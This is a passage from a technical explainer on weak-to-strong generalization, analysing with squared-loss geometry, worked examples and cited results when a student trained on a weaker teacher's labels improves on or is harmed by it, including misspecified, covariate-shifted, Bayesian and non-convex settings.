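With A = 1 and a teacher's risk of 4, the student's risk cannot exceed 9. For a linear class, the two parts are at right angles, which lowers this limit to 5, and the size-only student reaches it. The bound keeps the student's risk finite, but it does not determine whether the student is better or worse than its teacher. It also requires a convex class, since in a non-convex class a tiny change in the labels can move the student from one member to a distant one.

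### The target moves with the inputs

The distances in these formulas are averages over inputs, so changing how often each input occurs can change which member of the class is closest, even if every input keeps the same label.

The best straight-line fit to x², without noise, has a slope equal to the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x. The line passes through the point whose coordinates are the average of x and the average of x².

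| Inputs spread evenly over | Average x | Average x² | Slope | Best line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 | x − 1/6 |
| 1 to 2 | 3/2 | 7/3 | 3 | 3x − 13/6 |

Each line has an average squared error of about 0.0056 on its own interval. The first line's error between 1 and 2 is about 1.34, or 241 times as large. It was a very good approximation where the training data lay, but one could not have told from those data how badly it would do elsewhere.

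Buja and colleagues prove that the best-fitting line depends on the distribution of inputs exactly when the average label is a nonlinear function of the inputs. If the average label is linear, the best fit is that same line for any distribution of inputs. They conclude that two studies can correctly fit the same model to the same relationship and still get different coefficients because they sampled different inputs. They also conclude that a model looks better specified over a narrow range of inputs. For example, the best single line over the whole interval from 0 to 2 has 16 times the error of either of the two short lines.

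In weak-to-strong training, the labels follow the teacher g rather than the target f. Even when the problem is realizable, meaning that f lies in the student's class, g may lie outside it, so what the student converges to can depend on the input distribution. Suppose prices depend only on size u, with f = 2u, and the teacher is g = 4u + v, where v is location. The developer collects labels in a second town, where 90% of houses are either large and central or small and remote. Size now partly predicts location, so the multiple of u that best fits the teacher's labels is 4.8u instead of 4u. True labels would give 2u in either town.

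The guarantee holds in the town where the developer collected the labels. The teacher's risk there is 8.2 and the student's is 7.84, and the gain of 0.36 equals the misfit. If the developer then uses the student in the original town, its risk is still 7.84, but the teacher's is only 5. So even with realizability, the student can do worse than the teacher when the inputs change. The student learned part of the teacher's error about location as an error about size, and it keeps that error in the original town.

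This could matter in practice if weak supervisors mostly label cases they find easy and developers want to use the student on harder ones. Statisticians call it *covariate shift* when the inputs change but the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same. Hidetoshi Shimodaira's 2000 paper proposed weighting each training example by how common its input is in the intended use, divided by how common it is in the training data. In the second town, houses that fit the usual pattern would get a weight of 5/9 and the exceptions a weight of 5. The student would then converge to 4u, as if it had trained in the original town.

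Weighting makes the fit less precise because a few rare houses carry much of the influence. A hundred weighted examples from the second town give about the same precision as 36 ordinary examples from the original one. For this reason, Shimodaira also considered partial weights, which accept some bias in return for less variance. Weights cannot help when the training data contain no examples of the inputs that matter, as with a line fitted between 0 and 1 for use between 1 and 2. Even when the weights work perfectly, they only bring the student to the right version of Pg, and the transmitted error remains.

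### Bayesian students

A Bayesian learner keeps a probability for every model in its class instead of choosing one. It starts with *prior* probabilities and updates them with data to get a *posterior*. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) prove in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* that when every model in the class is wrong, the posterior still concentrates, under suitable conditions, near the models with the smallest KL divergence from the distribution that generated the data. With unlimited weak labels and squared loss, a Bayesian student therefore also converges to Pg and becomes increasingly certain of it.

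This certainty can be misplaced even among equally good models. If a coin is fair, the earlier models with chances of 0.4 and 0.6 are equally far from the truth. After 10,000 flips, a difference of 100 between the numbers of heads and tails is ordinary. If the two models have equal prior probability, that difference puts the odds in favour of one of them at about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1.

The theorem's conditions are also stronger than those for a correct model, where a standard requirement is that the prior gives some probability to the neighbourhood of the best distribution. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) uses examples to show that a misspecified model needs further assumptions.

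Grünwald and van Ommen found that the posterior can go badly wrong at realistic sample sizes, even in linear regression. In their simplest experiment, the true mean of y is 0 for every x. A fair coin flip decides whether each data point has a random x between −1 and 1 and a y with Gaussian noise, or lies exactly at x = 0, y = 0. The learner considers polynomials of every degree up to 50, including the correct constant function. Its model is wrong only in assuming that the amount of noise is the same everywhere.

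After training on 100 points, standard Bayesian regression produced a wavy curve that predicted poorly. It predicted very well when Grünwald and van Ommen removed the noiseless points, which all lay exactly on the correct line, and trained it only on the rest.

The cause is that the model's probability distributions do not form a convex class, even though its polynomials do, because an average of two Gaussians with different means is not itself a Gaussian. De Heide, Grünwald and van Ommen explain in *Bayesian Inconsistency under Model Misspecification* that the Bayesian average can therefore lie outside the model and be a mixture of bad distributions. In this experiment, the mixture combines wavy polynomials that agree near x = 0 and disagree elsewhere, so it has little spread at zero and more spread away from it. This matches the uneven noise better than any single polynomial can. The mixture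 scores well on log-probability, even though the individual polynomials and their average curve have large squared errors.

Larger classes make the problem worse. In Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiment, only four input variables affect y. The longer first version of their paper (2014) compares learners that can use up to 50 or up to 100 variables. When the noise assumption was correct, the extra variables made essentially no difference. When it was wrong, both learners eventually recovered, but the one with 100 variables needed far more data. This pattern suggests that a learner with infinitely many variables would never recover, though Grünwald and van Ommen stress that finite experiments cannot prove this.

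Their remedy, SafeBayes, reduces the data's influence on the posterior by raising the likelihood to a power η, where η = 1 is standard Bayesian updating and η = 0 ignores the data. To choose η, the method goes through the data in order and tests how well individual models drawn from the posterior predict the next point. It tests individual models rather than their average because the average's good score causes the problem. In the polynomial example, it chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted well. In the main experiments, it needed about twice as many examples as with a correct model, as expected when half the points carry almost no information.

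Weak labels could plausibly have the same uneven noise, for example if a supervisor is consistent on easy inputs and erratic on hard ones. Grünwald and van Ommen did not study weak labels, and ordinary finetuning does not average over a posterior, so their results apply most directly to Bayesian linear heads. SafeBayes could speed up convergence to the pseudo-true target for those heads. But it tests its predictions against the labels it trains on, so with weak labels that target is still Pg.

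## When does a misspecified student still gain, and when is it harmed?

With a linear class and unlimited weak labels, the student ends up at Pg with a risk of A + ‖Pe‖². To see whether this improves on the teacher, split the teacher's error e into its transmitted part Pe and its filtered part Qe. These are at right angles, so

teacher's risk = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖²

Subtracting the student's risk gives

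gain = ‖Qe‖² − A

This result is Theorem B.8 of Li and Cai, and it is exact. Both models have the transmitted error, so it cancels when they are compared. The student avoids the teacher's filtered error but adds the approximation error A, so it does better than the teacher if the filtered error is larger than A and worse if it is smaller. In a realizable problem A is zero, so the student cannot do worse than the teacher.

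In the town where f = 2u + v, A is 1. A teacher of 4u + v has no filtered error, so the student's gain is −1, as before. A teacher of 4u − v has the wrong sign on location, which raises the filtered error to 4 and the same student's gain to 3.

### When the teacher is right about something the student cannot express

We can also write the gain in terms of the misfit. The filtered error Qe is the difference between Qg, the part of the teacher's labels that the student drops, and Qf, the part of the target that the student cannot express. Since A = ‖Qf‖² and M = ‖Qg‖²,

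gain = ‖Qg − Qf‖² − ‖Qf‖² = M − 2⟨Qg, Qf⟩

The first term is the gain the realizable theorem guarantees, and the second corrects it for misspecification. If the teacher's dropped part is unrelated to the missing part of the target, their average product is zero and the gain equals the misfit, even though the student is misspecified. If the two tend to have opposite signs, the gain is larger than the misfit. If they tend to have the same sign, the teacher is partly right about something the student cannot express, and the gain is smaller than the misfit.

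By the first version of the formula, harm occurs exactly when Qg is closer to Qf than zero is. The student in effect predicts zero for the part of the problem outside its class, so it is harmed when the teacher's prediction of that part is better than zero. A partly right teacher doesn't always meet this condition, but it is not hard to meet. A prediction with the right pattern meets it as long as it is less than twice the right size.

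The formula also explains why the trend in Charikar and colleagues' plots reversed when the teacher had the better representation. In that case, the weak labels were essentially the true labels, so Qg nearly equaled Qf, the correction was about 2M, and the gain was about −M.

### A worked example

Let x and h be two uncorrelated features, each with a mean square of 1. The student can learn any multiple of x but cannot use h. The target is f = x + 0.5h, and the teacher is g = ch, where c is a constant.

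The closest multiple of x to any multiple of h is zero, so the student predicts zero for every input, whatever c is. Its risk is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. With true labels, it would have learned x and had a risk of 0.25, so A = 0.25. The teacher's risk is 1 + (c − 0.5)², so the gain is c² − c. The formula gives the same result, because the misfit is c² and the correction is 2 × c × 0.5 = c.

| c | Teacher's risk | Student's risk | Misfit | Correction 2⟨Qg, Qf⟩ | Gain |
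|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.25 | 1.25 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The student loses for every c between 0 and 1, and it loses most at c = 0.5, where the teacher has the right weight on h. At c = −0.5 the misfit is the same, but the student gains because the teacher's weight on h has the wrong sign. At c = 2 the teacher exaggerates the effect of h fourfold, so the student does better by leaving h out.

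The student is the stronger model in every row, since its risk would be 0.25 with true labels and the teacher's is never below 1. At c = 0.5, the student learns nothing, because the labels contain no information about x and the student cannot use what they contain about h. Its risk is 1.25 against the teacher's 1, even though the teacher is right about h and the student can learn x, so together they could reproduce the target exactly.

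The student's risk is also the same in every row, so the harm at c = 0.5 comes from a better teacher. Improving the teacher from c = 2 to c = 0.5 would turn a gain of 2 into a harm of 0.25 without changing the student. Li and Cai therefore use the sign of the gain for a deployment decision, whether to train the student on some labels or use those labels directly. The gain is a poor guide to choosing teachers, as the first section's example with two teachers showed. Li and Cai also prove that if a developer mixes several teachers' labels in a weighted average, with no negative weights, some single teacher always gives the largest gain. Maximizing the gain would therefore rule out averaging even when averaging produces the best student.

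### Teachers with the same accuracy can have opposite effects

Li and Cai give another example in which even the teachers' exact risks do not determine whether the student gains or is harmed. The approximation error is 2, and the two teachers have risks of 8 and 2. One teacher's error lies entirely inside the student class, and the other's lies entirely outside it.

| | Larger error outside the class | Larger error inside the class |
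|---|---|---|
| Student's risk with the teacher of risk 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Student's risk with the teacher of risk 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Teachers' average risk | 5 | 5 |
| Students' average risk | 3 | 6 |
| Average gain | 2 | −1 |

Both columns use the same target, class and error sizes. They differ only in where the larger error is, and this reverses the average result.

If the teacher's risk is below A, harm is certain, because no member of the student's class has a risk lower than A and so every student from that class does worse than the teacher. If the teacher's risk is above A, the range of student risks in the previous section allows either a gain or a harm. A student is called stronger when its teacher's risk is above A, so a stronger student avoids the case where harm is certain but can still be harmed.

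### A lower bound on the gain for every convex class

The exact formula requires a linear class. For any closed convex class, a lower bound follows from the equation in the proof of the original guarantee, which holds for any three functions:

gain = M + 2⟨g − s, s − f⟩

In the realizable case, the cross term on the right could not be negative because the target was in the class. A misspecified student's class does not contain f, but it does contain Pf, so we can split the cross term there:

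⟨g − s, s − f⟩ = ⟨g − s, s − Pf⟩ + ⟨g − s, Pf − f⟩

The original argument applies to Pf, so the first part on the right is zero or positive. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the second part can be no lower than −‖g − s‖ × ‖Pf − f‖, which is −√(MA). Therefore

gain ≥ M − 2√(MA)

This bound is much tighter than Theorem 2 of Charikar and colleagues, whose √A term does not shrink with the misfit. For the three teachers in the earlier table with f = 2u + 0.1v, the new bound equals the actual gains of 0.80, 0.03 and −0.01. It is exact here because the student is missing only one feature, location, and each teacher gives that feature a weight with the right sign.

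Completing the square puts the bound in a more useful form:

gain ≥ (√M − √A)² − A

If the misfit M is more than four times the approximation error A, then √M − √A is greater than √A, so the right side is positive and a gain is guaranteed. For a linear class, this is because a Qg more than twice as long as Qf is further from Qf than zero is, whichever way it points.

In the worked example, A is 0.25, so the guarantee begins when the misfit exceeds 1. The student starts to gain at exactly that point when c is positive, but much earlier when c is negative, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. It can also be hard to meet. If predictions lie between 0 and 1 and A is 0.01, the misfit must exceed 0.04, which means that the student's predictions typically differ from its training labels by more than 0.2. A student that closely fits its labels can meet this condition only if its class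 is very close to realizable.

The squared term in the bound is never negative, so harm never exceeds the approximation error A. A linear student reaches this limit when the teacher is exactly right about everything the student cannot express, as at c = 0.5.

This cap improves on the limit in the previous section, which allowed a student's risk of up to (√A + √(teacher's risk))². The new limit is the teacher's risk plus A, and it now covers every closed convex class. With A = 1 and a teacher's risk of 4, the limit falls from 9 to 5. If the student is stronger than the teacher, A is less than the teacher's risk, so the student's risk must be less than twice the teacher's. The student can still end up worse than its teacher, even if it could have been far better.

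For classes that are convex but not linear, the bound can be very pessimistic. Suppose again that f = 2u + v and g = 4u + v, but the developer caps the student's weight on size at 3. The misfit is 2 and A is 1, so the bound allows a harm of up to about 0.83. The student actually gains 2 because the cap blocks some of the transmitted error, an effect the bound does not account for.

### What the bounds assume

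Both the exact formula and the bound assume squared loss, a student that exactly minimizes its average loss over all inputs, and the same distribution of inputs in training and in use. They rely on the geometry of squared distances, so they do not automatically hold for the cross-entropy loss used to train most classifiers.

The assumption about inputs matters even in realizable problems. The student in the previous section that trained in one town and worked in another had zero approximation error in both, so the cap would have ruled out any harm. But its harm was 2.84 in the town where the developer used it. The cap applies only if the developer computes the misfit, A and both risks on the student's training inputs.

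Exact minimization matters because, as Li and Cai show, the gain for a general linear learning rule has an extra term. This term depends on how the rule's own bias lines up with the errors it passes on from the teacher. It vanishes for every target and teacher only if the rule is a projection, so students trained with a penalty on large weights need a separate analysis.

A finite training set also moves the student away from the exact minimum. Because the student fits its training examples more closely than new ones, the misfit measured on those examples will usually be too low, so a developer should measure it on fresh inputs that the teacher has labelled. A is harder to measure because its definition involves the target.

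### Why more weak labels do not remove the harm

Harm in these formulas is systematic because it depends on the positions of g, f and Pg, and more weak labels only bring the student closer to Pg. If x and h in the worked example are independent coin flips worth +1 or −1, and c = 0.5, the average harm after n weak labels is exactly 0.25 + 0.25/n, so it never falls below 0.25. Training for longer or with a better optimizer doesn't remove this harm either.

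Extra weak labels can reverse a student's gain. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* studies a linear regression teacher and student with the same features. The teacher trains on true labels, and the student trains on the teacher's predictions for new inputs. The student outperforms the teacher only when the number of those predictions is in an intermediate range. It learns too little from fewer predictions and also learns the teacher's noise from more. This result doesn't depend on misspecification, because a student with enough weak labels copies any teacher in its class.

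True labels do help a misspecified student, but a large supply of weak ones can swamp them. Suppose a share λ of the training labels are true and the rest come from the teacher. A linear student that treats all labels alike converges to a weighted average of its two possible destinations, λPf + (1 − λ)Pg, and its risk is

A + (1 − λ)²‖Pe‖²

In the worked example with c = 0.5, the student's risk is 0.25 + (1 − λ)². Ignoring sampling noise, a student trained on 100 true labels and 500 weak ones has a risk of 0.94, slightly better than the teacher's 1. Increasing the number of weak labels to 9,900 raises the student's risk to 1.23. Training on the 100 true labels alone would have given a risk of about 0.25.

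### An earlier case: unlabelled data and misspecified classifiers

A similar effect occurs in *semi-supervised learning*, which trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Cozman and Cohen's *Risks of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006) explains why adding unlabelled data sometimes makes a classifier worse.

They study *generative* classifiers, which model how inputs and labels occur together. A model of this kind also implies how often each input should occur, so unlabelled inputs affect the fit. Let x now stand for an input, y for its label and θ for the model's parameters, and let λ again be the share of examples with true labels. Cozman and Cohen prove that, as data accumulate, maximum likelihood converges to the θ that maximizes

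λ E[log p(x, y | θ)] + (1 − λ) E[log p(x | θ)]

The first term measures how well the model predicts inputs and labels together, and the second measures how well it predicts inputs alone. If the model is correct, the same parameters maximize both terms, and unlabelled data make the estimate more precise. If the model is misspecified, different parameters can maximize each term. As the share of unlabelled data grows, the estimate moves from the parameters that maximize the first term towards those that maximize the second. If the second set of parameters gives a higher classification error, adding enough unlabelled data raises the error. The proof applies the results on misspecified models by Berk, Huber and White, described in the previous section.

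Their simplest example is a made-up problem of predicting a baby's sex from whether the mother craved chocolate and whether she gained much weight. In the true process, sex affects craving and craving affects weight gain. The classifier wrongly assumes that craving and weight gain are unrelated once the baby's sex is known. A friend supplies the correct rates of craving among mothers of boys and mothers of girls, and the classifier estimates the rest.

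| | With labelled data | With unlabelled data dominating |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of low weight gain, girl | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Estimated chance of low weight gain, boy | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Prediction for craving and low weight gain | Boy | Girl |
| Error rate | 15% | 22% |

The estimates from labelled data are correct, and they lead to the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve, despite the wrong assumption. Unlabelled data show a strong relationship between craving and weight gain. The model can account for this only through the baby's sex, so fitting it to these data exaggerates the effect of sex on weight gain. The resulting estimates reproduce the true frequencies of every combination of craving and weight gain. A developer who checked the model against the unlabelled data would find a perfect fit, better than that of the labelled estimates, even though the classifier had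 become worse.

As in the worked example with x and h, misspecification alone does not determine whether the student gains or is harmed. In a second example, Cozman and Cohen use two classes of points in the plane and a classifier that assumes the two coordinates are uncorrelated within each class. The classifier only has to estimate how common each class is. When the true correlation in one class is 0.8, training on labelled data gives an error of 7.4%, and unlabelled data raise it to 8.1%. When the correlation is −0.8, the classifier's assumption is just as far off, but unlabelled data move its boundary closer to the best available line and reduce the error. When the correlation is −0.2, a mixture with about 8% labelled data gives the best line.

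Some researchers had blamed such results on numerical problems in the *EM algorithm*, the usual method for fitting these models. Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo, in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models and Bayesian Networks*, stress that the effect would remain without those problems, because it exists in the exact maximum-likelihood solution. Simulations reported by Cozman and Cohen support this account. More unlabelled data improved classifiers whose assumptions matched the data, but could increase the error when the data violated those assumptions.

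A wrong model is only part of the reason unlabelled data can harm a classifier. The unlabelled data must also lead to a different and worse classifier than labelled data would. Other researchers told Cozman and colleagues that the harm was no surprise, since anything can happen when a model is wrong. Cozman and colleagues replied that every classifier is an inexact model of reality, yet more labelled data almost always help, even in cases where unlabelled data do harm.

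The same trade-off appeared in real data. On the Adult benchmark, unlabelled examples helped when there were only 30 labelled ones and hurt when there were more. With 30 labels, the estimates vary so much from sample to sample that extra stability is worth some systematic error. With thousands, the classifier is already close to the better one that labelled data alone would eventually produce, and unlabelled data mainly move it away from that. On the Shuttle benchmark, Cozman and colleagues had 100 labelled examples and 43,400 unlabelled ones, and the error rose steadily as they shifted weight from the labelled examples to the unlabelled ones.

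Semi-supervised learning is only a partial parallel to weak-to-strong training. It has no teacher, and harm means doing worse than a classifier trained on the labelled data alone. A correct model protects a semi-supervised classifier because labelled and unlabelled data then lead to the same classifier. Realizability protects a weak-to-strong student less, because errors passed on by the teacher can still keep it far from what it would have learned from true labels.

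Statisticians have since looked for ways to use unlabelled data without this risk. *Dependable Exploitation of High-Dimensional Unlabeled Data in an Assumption-Lean Framework* (2026) studies how to estimate the best linear fit precisely in regressions with many variables. A simple correction based on unlabelled data improves precision only if the analyst can also estimate the true, possibly nonlinear, relationship well enough. Otherwise, it can reduce precision. The paper proposes an estimator that is always at least as precise as one based on labelled data alone. The method needs some true labels, which a student trained only on its teacher's labels does not have.

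## What goes wrong when the student class is not convex?

For a closed convex class, harm never exceeds the approximation error A, so a realizable student cannot do worse than its teacher. This guarantee no longer holds without convexity, and most neural networks do not form convex classes. For example, a network with one hidden unit that switches from 0 to 1 at some input value can produce only a single step. The average of two such networks with different switching points has two steps, so no network in the class can produce it. For the same reason, finetuning a whole network generally searches a non-convex class.

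### Harm in a realizable problem

Suppose the target is 0 for every input and the student class contains only two functions, the constant 0 and the constant 1. The problem is realizable because the class contains the target. A teacher that always predicts 0.51 has a risk of 0.26. The function in the class closest to this teacher is the constant 1, so the student always predicts 1 and has a risk of 1. A teacher that always predicts 0.49 has almost the same risk, 0.24, but its student always predicts 0, which is correct.

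With the first teacher, the proof of the guarantee fails at step 3, as it did in the misspecified town, but for a different reason. The class contains the target but not the points between it and the student. A small step from the student at 1 towards the target would lead to a point such as 0.9, which is closer to the teacher but outside the class. In a convex class, the misfit of 0.24 would guarantee a gain of at least 0.24. Here the cross term is 2 × (−0.49) × 1 = −0.98, so the gain is 0.24 − 0.98 = −0.74.

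In a convex class, the student moves at most as far as the teacher does, but in this non-convex class, moving the teacher from 0.4999 to 0.5001 moves the pseudo-true target from 0 to 1. A developer with two almost identical teachers could therefore get one perfect student and one very bad one, even though the two misfits would be equal.

The same jump can also help the student. Suppose the target is in the class and every other member is at least a distance d from it. If the teacher is less than d/2 from the target, the target is the closest member to the teacher, and the student recovers it exactly. If the teacher's error is slightly larger, the student can land on another member and end up further from the target than the teacher is.

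### How much harm is possible

The triangle inequality limits the damage. In a realizable problem, the student is at least as close to the teacher as the target is, because training could have chosen the target. So

‖s − f‖ ≤ ‖s − g‖ + ‖g − f‖ ≤ 2‖g − f‖

Squaring both sides gives

student's risk ≤ 4 × teacher's risk

In the example with a teacher of 0.51, the student's risk is 3.84 times the teacher's. This ratio approaches 4 as the teacher approaches 0.5 from above, so no factor smaller than 4 would hold for every class.

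This bound only requires the student to fit the teacher's labels at least as well as the target does, not to minimize the error exactly. This helps because the best fit in a non-convex class can be very hard to find. Lee (1996), in *Agnostic Learning and Single Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, showed that for many networks with one hidden layer, probably no efficient algorithm can reliably get close to the best fit.

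If the problem is misspecified, training could still have chosen Pf, a member at distance √A from the target. The student is therefore no further from the teacher than Pf is, and Pf is at most ‖g − f‖ + √A from the teacher. The same argument then gives

√(student's risk) ≤ 2√(teacher's risk) + √A

For a teacher with a risk of 4, the upper limits on the student's risk are:

| | Closed convex class | Any class |
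|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 4 | 16 |
| A = 1 | 5 | 25 |

A student's risk can actually reach the limit of 25. Suppose the target is 0 and the class contains only the constants −1 and 5, so that A is 1. A teacher that always predicts 2.01 has a risk of about 4. Its prediction is slightly closer to 5 than to −1, so the student picks 5 and has a risk of 25.

The triangle inequality also gives a limit that a developer can partly measure:

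√(student's risk) ≤ √(teacher's risk) + √M

A small misfit therefore limits the harm in any class. A large misfit guarantees a large gain in a realizable convex class, but in a non-convex class the student may have moved far away from the target.

### Allowing averages removes the harm and the gain

The *convex hull* of a class is the set of all weighted averages of its members. If the class contains only the constants 0 and 1, its hull contains every constant from 0 to 1. The table compares students from this class and from its hull when the target is 0.

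| Teacher | Teacher's risk | Student from {0, 1} | Gain | Student from the hull | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.49 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.26 | 1 | −0.74 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1.44 | 1 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.44 |

The hull contains the two middle teachers, so students chosen from it copy them. This removes the harm from the 0.51 teacher, but also the perfect correction of the 0.49 teacher. Allowing averages makes no difference for the teachers outside the hull.

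If the two middle teachers are equally likely, the average risk is 0.5 with the two-constant class and 0.25 with its convex hull. The hull is safer for a developer who cannot tell the teachers apart, although a student chosen from it cannot improve on either teacher.

### Non-convex classes can need many more labels

Non-convexity also affects how quickly a student approaches its pseudo-true target. Lee, Bartlett and Williamson (1998), in *The importance of convexity in learning with squared loss*, studied *agnostic learning*, where the learner knows nothing about how the labels arise. It must find a member of the class whose average squared error on new labels is within ε of the best member's, with probability at least 1 − δ. They compared the number of examples this requires in the worst case:

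- For a non-convex class, it is at least of order ln(1/δ)/ε².
- For a convex class of finite complexity, it is at most of order (1/ε)(ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)).

Halving ε takes about four times as many examples in a non-convex class, but only slightly more than twice as many in a convex one.

The class containing only the constants 0 and 1, which Lee uses as an example, shows where the difference comes from. Suppose each label is 1 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise. The constant 1 has an average squared error of 0.49 and the constant 0 has one of 0.51, so the wrong choice raises the error by only 0.02. But a learner needs about 6,800 labels to choose correctly 95% of the time, because the majority is so slight. A learner that can use the hull predicts the average of the labels it has seen. With about 50 labels, 95% of the time its error is within 0.02 of the error of the best constant in the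 hull.

A teacher whose labels contain no noise creates the same difficulty if it labels 51% of inputs as 1.

The slow rate does not apply to every problem. *Deep learning* (2021), a survey of statistical theory, explains that squared loss allows fast rates if the class is convex or contains the function that gives the average label for each input. The second condition is realizability in ordinary learning, but in weak-to-strong training it means that the student class contains the teacher, which rules out any gain with unlimited data. Such gains therefore require a class that excludes the teacher, and non-convexity can then slow learning even if the student can represent the truth.

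A slow rate also does more harm here than the size of ε suggests. In a convex class, a student that fits the labels almost as well as possible must be close to the ideal student, but in a non-convex class it can be far away. For the teacher that outputs 0.51, the constants 0 and 1 fit the labels almost equally well, with squared errors of 0.26 and 0.24, but one has a risk of 0 and the other has a risk of 1.

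For convex classes, the fast rate improves on Theorem 2 of Charikar and colleagues. If the excess error on the labels shrinks roughly as 1/n, so does the squared distance between the trained student and the ideal one. The theorem's n^−¼ terms then become roughly n^−½, so halving them takes about four times as many examples instead of sixteen.

In *Agnostic Learning Nonconvex Function Classes*, Mendelson and Williamson (2002) found a gap in the proof of the lower bound for non-convex classes and showed that fast rates are still possible for most label sources. The rate depends on how far the average labels are from a function with two equally good approximations in the class. If the class contains only the constants 0 and 1, that function is the constant 0.5. Three labels are enough to choose the better constant 97% of the time if each label is 1 with probability 0.9, but many more are needed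 if that probability is 0.51.

*Correction to "The Importance of Convexity in Learning With Squared Loss"* (Lee, Bartlett and Williamson, 2008) acknowledges the error. The lower bound still holds for finite-dimensional classes and for all the examples in the original paper, including networks that combine a fixed number of threshold units. According to *From Stochastic Mixability to Fast Rates* (2014), the best known fast-rate bounds contain a constant that grows without limit as two members of the class become equally good.

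A learner can avoid the slow rate by choosing a function outside the class. Liang, Rakhlin and Sridharan (2015) analysed a two-step method that does this for non-convex classes and reduces to ordinary error minimization for convex ones. Lee and colleagues instead recommended learning the convex hull, which approximates the labels better and needs few extra examples. This is good advice when the labels are true, but with weak labels a better approximation can also copy more of the teacher's mistakes, as the hull did with the teacher of 0.49.

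### Experiments with non-convex heads

Charikar and colleagues tested whether the relationship between gain and misfit holds without convexity. They repeated their synthetic experiment with the pretrained 8-layer student and 2-layer teacher, but made the class non-convex by passing the output of each linear head through a nonlinear function. They tried tanh and the sigmoid, which squash the output into a fixed range, and ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The misfit still predicted the gain well in all three cases, and they suggested that their result may hold more generally.

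A curved class shows how this can happen even though the theorem no longer applies. In the town example, u stands for size and v for location. Suppose the student can learn any formula au + bv with a² + b² = 1. This class is a circle on the map, and it is not convex because it excludes the points inside. Let the target be u.

| Teacher | Teacher's risk | Student | Student's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
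| 0.9u + 0.3v | 0.100 | 0.95u + 0.32v | 0.103 |
| −0.1u | 1.21 | −u | 4 |

The first teacher is close to the target, where the circle is nearly straight, so the student behaves almost as if its class were linear. It does worse than its teacher by only 0.003. The second teacher is near the circle's centre, and its student ends up on the opposite side of the circle from the target.

The teachers in the experiments had each trained on 2,000 true labels, so they were probably more like the first teacher than the second. If so, the experiments are good evidence that mild curvature does little damage when the teacher is reasonably accurate. They are weaker evidence about poor teachers, or about finetuning whole networks, where very different functions may fit the labels about equally well.

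### A theorem that averages over teachers

Theorem 4.1 of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, the bound that needs neither convexity nor realizability, treats the teacher and student as random, because they depend on which training data they happened to receive. The theorem covers a family of losses, and its squared-loss version follows from the equation in step 2 of the original proof:

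gain = M + 2⟨g − s, s − f⟩

Many different teachers could have led to the same student. Let ḡ be their average, weighted by how likely each one is given that student. The paper calls ḡ the *posterior mean teacher*. Averaging the equation over teachers, with the student held fixed, replaces g in the last term with ḡ. Averaging over students as well gives

E[gain] = E[M] + 2E⟨ḡ − s, s − f⟩

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then limits how negative the last term can be:

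E[gain] ≥ E[M] − 2√(E[student's risk]) × √(E‖s − ḡ‖²)

The quantity after the minus sign is the *residual*. If the student always equals its posterior mean teacher, the residual is zero and the average gain equals the average misfit, for any class and any target.

The paper also splits the misfit in two:

E[M] = E‖s − ḡ‖² + E‖g − ḡ‖²

The first part of the misfit is the student's distance from its posterior mean teacher, which creates the residual. The second is the variation among teachers that could have produced the same student. Ideally, the misfit consists entirely of this variation, so the student averages out the differences among the teachers and keeps what they have in common.

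With a single fixed teacher, there is no variation to average out. The posterior mean teacher is the teacher itself, and the bound becomes

gain ≥ M − 2√(M × student's risk)

This follows from the triangle inequality, so in this case the theorem adds nothing to the earlier bounds. The same thing happens when the teacher can be inferred from the student. Suppose the teacher is equally likely to be 0.49 or 0.51, the target is 0, and the class contains only the constants 0 and 1. The student is then 0 if the teacher is 0.49 and 1 if it is 0.51. The average misfit is 0.24, but the residual is 0.69, so the theorem does not guarantee a gain. The actual average gain is −0.25.

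### The ridge regression example

The paper shows that the residual can vanish while the misfit stays positive by analysing a student that learns by *ridge regression*, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The teacher is a linear function of its inputs with d random weights. Each weight has variance B around some mean, and the inputs are scaled so that this variation contributes B to the average squared prediction. The student computes many fixed random features from the same inputs and trains only a final layer on them, using n labels from the teacher.

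The paper then lets d and n grow together, so that n/d approaches a constant γ₂ between 0 and 1, while the number of student features grows faster than d. In this limit, the average misfit approaches

B(1 − γ₂)

With n labels, the student can learn only n of the teacher's d independent directions. It copies the teacher in these and predicts almost nothing in the rest, which are a fraction 1 − γ₂ of the total. The misfit is therefore about B(1 − γ₂), or 0.75B if the teacher has 1,000 weights and the student is trained on 250 labels. The paper proves that the residual approaches zero, so the average gain is also B(1 − γ₂).

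The residual vanishes because the squared length of the teachers' mean weight vector is assumed to stay below a fixed constant as d grows. The average teacher's squared prediction is this squared length divided by d, so it shrinks to zero. A student that predicts zero in the directions it has not seen therefore matches the average teacher in the limit.

But this also means that the teachers contain almost no information about any fixed target. In the limit, the teacher's average risk is ‖f‖² + B and the student's is ‖f‖² + γ₂B. The student does better because it copies less noise. It would do even better with fewer labels, and a model that always predicted zero would beat both. The lay summary of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* recommends learning from "the common signal behind weak supervision", but in this example that signal disappears.

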